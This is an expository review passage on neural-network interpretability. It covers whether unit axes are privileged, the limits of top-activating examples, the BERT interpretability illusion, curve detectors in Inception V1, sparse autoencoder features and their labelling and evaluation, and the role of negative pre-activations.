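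De Varda and colleagues matched model units to small regions of the human brain's language network, recorded with fMRI. Rotating the models' axes lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Each region contains a great many neurons, so this is not evidence about single cells. In most models, the original axes also matched linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than rotated axes did. But a rotation chosen to maximize the match did better than the original axes in every model and on every comparison, usually by a wide margin. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the original axes "partially canonical", and add that in sensory cortex and vision networks these axes come much closer to the best rotation.

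One likely reason for privileged axes is that units apply thresholds individually. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests the hypothesis that such nonlinear steps make some axes better for a task than others. For example, replacing negative values with zero turns the pair (10, −10) into (10, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about (14, 0), which the threshold leaves unchanged, so rotating back recovers (10, −10). The choice of axes therefore affects what the next layer receives.

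*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves theorems based on a related idea. If two networks are close to the smallest that can solve a sufficiently hard task, and their adjacent layers match up to a linear transformation, then their individual units must match too. This may not cover every case. De Varda and colleagues found privileged axes in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, even though no unit-by-unit threshold acts on that total. The preference for these axes was close to zero before training and grew during it. The researchers suspect that it comes from the training algorithm, which scales each connection's adjustment separately.

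The two sides' evidence is compatible. The rotation argument proves that a population could make the same distinctions with different tuning, while the matching experiments show that trained systems tend to arrive at similar tuning anyway. The experiments are a good reason to study single units, but they offer less support for describing a unit by its optimal stimulus, because they compare responses across a whole set of stimuli. De Varda and colleagues also point out that a privileged axis need not encode a single feature.

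Tuning that recurs across training runs also does not reveal what a unit is for. Sejnowski and Lehky retrained their network many times from different random weights, and similar receptive fields appeared every time. Those fields also resembled the ones in visual cortex, which serves many purposes besides judging curvature. A task may constrain the tuning of the units that solve it, but if several tasks favour the same oriented receptive fields, an experimenter cannot infer the task from the field.

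## Top-activating examples of units in artificial networks

Researchers can measure the response function of a unit in an artificial network far more thoroughly than that of a neuron in a brain. Most network units respond identically each time they receive the same input, and a computer can record their responses to millions of inputs. But people can look at only a tiny share of those inputs, and they usually choose the ones that activated the unit most.

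One way to find inputs that strongly activate a unit is feature visualization, which synthesizes an image by gradient ascent. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* credits the method to Erhan, who proposed it to find a unit's optimal stimulus at a fixed power. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images for early units contained lines and curves in particular places, and those for late units contained whole digits. The other way is to run a dataset through the network and keep the inputs that activate the unit most, called top-activating examples.

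Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthetic reference images with natural ones. Ten people looked at reference images for a feature map (a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions) in the image-recognition network Inception V1, then chose which of two new photographs activated the feature map more. They were right 82 per cent of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92 per cent after seeing natural ones. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants were right 65 per cent of the time after seeing a single synthetic image and 73 per cent after a single natural one, and experts did no better than lay people.

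Natural examples therefore seem to be the better guide to natural images. However, Borowski and colleagues took the test photographs from the two extremes of the activation range, to find the best performance people could reach. The 92 per cent measures how well people can tell the top of the range from the bottom. It would probably be lower for two photographs with middling activations.

The highest activation a synthetic image can reach also doesn't show how often a unit is active. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualization to a diffusion model, which generates a picture over many steps. The synthetic images for one feature showed a human figure, and the feature's activity peaked at three steps. Among those three, the images activated it most strongly at the step where it least often ranked among the most active features.

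### One neuron, several meanings

The top-activating examples for a unit can suggest different meanings in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in Google's language model BERT. They passed about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that most activated a given neuron in its last layer.

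For neuron 221, the top-activating sentences from a set of Quora questions were about what songs meant. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from a sample of online novels described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone using only one of these datasets would have had a clear and apparently well-supported account of the neuron. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets tested.

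As a control, Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the exercise with random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the neurons. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 sets for random directions and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. A shared theme among a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron encodes that theme, because the top examples for random directions share a theme about as often.

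The group explains the illusion partly by how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region will therefore often be neighbours and resemble one another, even if no feature they share becomes more common along that direction elsewhere. A few unusual sentences added to the problem. In the Quora data, the most outlying 1 per cent of sentences accounted for 48 per cent of all top activations, but the illusion persisted without them.

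In 38 per cent of comparisons, the top sentences from two datasets activated a neuron at overlapping levels. The neuron then responded about equally to sentences with nothing obvious in common, much as a visual unit can respond about equally to very different images. In the other comparisons, one dataset's top sentences activated the neuron less than the other's, so pooling the datasets would have hidden the pattern in the weaker set.

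Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions with a consistent meaning. For 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer in all four datasets as activation rose. This is far more than chance would produce. To find these pairs, the researchers had to divide the whole activation range into fifths and count words in each.

### A curve detector over its whole range

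In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a small family of units in Inception V1 in unusual detail. Feature visualization produced curves for all of them, even when the researchers rewarded the optimizer for making varied images. A unit could still respond more weakly to something quite different, so they examined one unit, 3b:379, over its whole range of activations.

The unit fires in 11 per cent of cases, and higher activations become exponentially rarer. To find out what different levels of activation meant, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The sample contained equal numbers from each band of activation.

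| Activation before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, tilted or broken by an angle |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images with no arc, some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The unit's strongest activations reliably came from curves, but they were so rare that they contributed little to its total activity. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation level a by its probability p(a), which gives the level's contribution to the unit's average output, a·p(a). By this measure, full and imperfect curves together made up 55 per cent of the total. If the positive activations follow an exact exponential distribution, the highest 0.1 per cent of all cases contribute only about 5 per cent of the total, and a page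 of top examples shows only a small fraction of those cases.

The researchers attribute the other 45 per cent mostly to labelling errors and noisy images. As evidence, they mapped which features in the previous layer had excited the unit and found subtle curves that Cammarata had missed. This evidence is not fully independent, because a map built from whatever excited a curve detector may look curved for almost any image.

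They also measured tuning curves, as a physiologist would. Each unit's curve was roughly Gaussian, and together the units in the family covered nearly all orientations. In tests with purpose-made drawings, the units kept responding despite large changes in radius, colour and brightness, and responded partially to angles that resembled a curve. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses tuning curves in the same way for units that respond where fine texture meets a smooth area.

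### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many units in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now often study directions in a layer's activity instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions. If **h** is the layer's activity on some input, the autoencoder computes

fᵢ = max(0, **w**ᵢ·**h** + bᵢ),

**ĥ** = **b** + Σ fᵢ**d**ᵢ,

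where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, **d**ᵢ is that feature's direction, **w**ᵢ and the b terms are learned, and **ĥ** is a reconstruction of **h**. Training minimizes

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, so only a few features are active on any one input. Each feature's activation is a number, so the feature has a response function, an optimum and flanks like any other unit.

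In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token (a word or piece of a word). *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses the same kind of tuning curve to show that some autoencoder features in Inception V1 fill gaps between the orientations of the known curve detectors.

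One of Claude's features responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues sampled about 1,000 activations of this feature and three others, across the range of activation strengths, and had another model rate how well each text fitted the feature's description. Texts that produced the strongest activations fitted closely, but those that produced weaker ones fitted less well. For the bridge feature, the texts with weaker activations included mentions of other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

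Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons. The activation might reflect confidence that a concept is present, as Barlow proposed for sensory neurons, or it might be highest for central examples of the concept and lower for related ideas. The autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, or the description might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at lower activations. A label based on the strongest activations applies to the whole range if activation reflects confidence, but if the description is wrong, the lower activations are the best place to discover it.

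### Labels that fail at lower activations

Some features seem to concern different subjects at high and low activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose top examples concern nuclear weapons, but which also activates more weakly on sentences about sending troops to Afghanistan and about an attack reported by Israeli media. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle but also to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts can activate the same neuron in different ranges. A moderate activation of such a neuron may be better evidence for some concepts than a high one.

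Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested how much this matters for automatically written labels. A language model read 40 examples that activated a feature and wrote a short description. A second model used the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The researchers tested each of more than 500 features on 100 texts that did not activate it and 100 that did, ten from each tenth of its activation range.

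Descriptions written from a feature's top examples were less accurate on average than those written from examples across its activation range. They were better for ruling out texts that did not activate the feature, but missed more of those that activated it weakly. One feature's top examples suggested the concept of a buffer. Examples from the whole range also included film or computer "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and a description that covered these too raised accuracy from 74 to 93 per cent.

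The opposite happened with another feature, whose top examples clearly concerned food and leftovers. That description was 89 per cent accurate. Examples from the whole range led the model to a vague statement about prepositions and articles that was only 54 per cent accurate, close to guessing. A broad sample can obscure a pattern that is obvious in the top examples. Paulo and colleagues also point out that researchers who use top examples both to write labels and to test them would never notice the first kind of failure.

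These tests depend on how well a model puts a pattern into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed that step in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They looked at sets of five short texts, four of which activated a feature to a similar degree and one of which did not activate it, and tried to pick the odd one out. Over 56 features from a small language model, they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Their accuracy was 78 per cent when the four texts came from the highest tenths of the activation range. It was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75 per cent even when activations were weak.

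In a variation, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of its activation range. If a feature only marked whether one concept was present, nobody could find the odd one out. When one text came from the lowest tenth and four from the highest, a language model identified the odd one 51 per cent of the time. When one came from the highest tenth and four from the lowest, its accuracy fell to about 13 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected by chance. Perhaps the model treated the strong example as the clearest case of what the weak ones had in common. Whatever the reason, weak and strong activations of these features were not interchangeable.

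### Tests that cannot detect a bad label

A common way to check a unit's label is to show people inputs that highly activate the unit and ask whether the label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example where this check fails. A unit is active for pets, and the test set consists of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three images that activate the unit show pets, which are also animals, so "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score.

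The flaw disappears if the measure also includes inputs that leave the unit inactive. One such measure divides the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the label by the number that do at least one. "Pet" then scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit by removing half of a correct concept's labels or adding wrong ones, which should lower the score. Only five passed both tests, and the common practice of checking highly activating inputs alone did not.

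A label can also be too broad in a way that shows only when someone writes new examples to fit it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an online catalogue had labelled as third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a related problem without using labels. They had a language model write texts similar to those that activated a feature, and many features with an apparently clear meaning often failed to respond. People confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones. On average, features responded less reliably in autoencoders with more features.

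Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured what weakly activating images add. They used 1,000 autoencoder features from each image-recognition network and dataset they tested. They gave a language model that accepts images some evidence about each feature, then had it judge which of two new photographs activated the feature more. The two photographs were similar overall but activated the feature to very different degrees. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one network, DINOv3. Guessing would give 50%.

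| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description written from top examples | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top examples | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and bottom examples | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top and bottom examples, plus edited images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Bottom examples helped most with birds and cars, where many properties occur together and a top example cannot show which one matters. They helped less on ImageNet, whose categories are more varied. Gu and colleagues made the edited images by strengthening or weakening the feature inside the network and decoding the result into a picture, which shows directly what changes with the feature. By contrast, volunteers in a study by Gondur and colleagues learned as much about ResNet50 units from preferred images alone as from a mixture. The closely matched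 pairs may have made the contrast more useful in Gu and colleagues' study.

Scores for individual features are less reliable than averages like these. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels or the wording. On three of their four measures, the ten best features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The rankings also differed between two collections of general web text, and specialized features are unlikely to explain that difference. The average over all features was much steadier, and the labels stayed similar even when their scores changed. This resembles the problem in BERT, except that here a label's score depends on the sample as well as the label's content.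 A difference like the one between 74 and 93 per cent for the buffer feature therefore needs checking with repeated draws before anyone relies on it.

### Activations below zero

Suppression doesn't show in the output of a rectified unit or the firing rate of a neuron with no baseline activity, but it does show in the unit's value before the ReLU. For the curve detector, this value was lower for curves in the wrong orientation than for no curve. But the next layer receives only the value after the ReLU, so the value before it reflects how the unit works more than what it transmits.

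Many language models use smoother functions such as GELU, which multiplies the summed input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. As z decreases from zero, the output dips slightly below zero and then returns towards it.

| Summed input | −7 | −2 | −0.75 | 0 | 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Output of GELU | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0 | 3.7 |

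*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose summed input averages −2.0. The input rises to between 3.5 and 3.9 for speech verbs such as "whispered" and falls to between −7.2 and −6.4, mostly for "is" and "are". Top examples would show only the speech verbs, although the negative extreme is farther from zero. They would therefore miss part of the neuron's tuning, but probably little of its output. After GELU, "is" produces an output of about 0 and a typical word about −0.05, so later layers receive nearly the same value for both.

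Small negative values can still matter. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that a model became much worse at grammar when only the negative summed inputs to a small set of neurons with unusual response distributions were set to zero. Doing the same to many more ordinary neurons left its grammar largely intact. In some networks, a second signal multiplies the activation function's output, so a slightly negative value can reverse the neuron's effect. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron that depends on such negative values.

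Most sparse autoencoders do not allow negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that they must therefore use two features for a pair of opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment, or lose one side. Its proposed method keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, so one feature can represent both opposites. The top examples of such a feature would show only one of them.

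### Sensitivity without noise

The argument that flanks are more informative than peaks depended on noise, which most network units lack. Without noise, an observer who can read a unit's output exactly can detect any change in the stimulus that alters the response. Fisher information is then infinite wherever the tuning curve's slope is not zero, so it is useless for comparing stimuli.

The most informative point on a Gaussian tuning curve depends on the noise researchers assume. It is σ from the peak if the noise is the same at every activation level, and √2·σ from the peak if the variance grows in proportion to the activation. One possible source of noise is interference from other features, since a later layer that reads one direction also picks up activity along any direction not exactly perpendicular to it.

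The slope requires no such assumption, and it shows that a curve detector's response, like a neuron's, reveals little about small changes around its best image. An experimenter can also compute the slope for every pixel at once, which nobody can do for a living neuron.

The slope of a unit's activation at a single image can be misleading. Cammarata and colleagues found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations. The average slope over a small range of images is probably a better measure of how the unit responds to a property such as orientation.

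### The case for top examples

Top-activating examples are quick to inspect and often give the right general idea of what a unit responds to. Cammarata and colleagues write that they understood the basics of their curve detectors at first glance. Months of study added the tuning width, the invariances and the responses to imperfect curves, but did not change the conclusion that the units detect curves.

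Cost is a weaker argument for using only top-activating examples when labels are written automatically. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their method can label a million features for about $200, and the labelling model reads 40 examples per feature no matter where in the activation range they come from.

Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations have the most effect on a model's behaviour, and that setting very weak ones to zero barely harms the autoencoder's reconstruction. When they fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is strong evidence that the label describes something the feature does, but the feature never reaches that value naturally, so the experiment doesn't test what it contributes at ordinary levels. A large activation also has its greater effect only when it occurs,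 and if activations follow an exponential distribution, the strongest tenth supply only about a third of the total activation.

The defence is most convincing for features that are active rarely and at much the same level each time. Paulo and colleagues suggest that a label need only predict whether such a feature is active, since this captures most of the variation in its activity. For a feature that is almost always silent, a perfect yes-or-no prediction explains

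1/(1 + c²)

of the variance, where c is the standard deviation of the non-zero activations divided by their mean. If c is 0.5, that is 80 per cent, and the level of activation adds little. If the activations are exponential, c is 1 and half of the variance remains unexplained. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a measure called responsiveness that tests this remaining part, by asking how well a description ranks texts by activation strength.

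Some researchers now combine top-activating examples with examples from across the activation range. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model that writes a feature's label receives up to ten top examples, which make a clear pattern easy to see, and five from each quarter of the range. The label is then tested on up to 50 texts from across that range and 50 that do not activate the feature.
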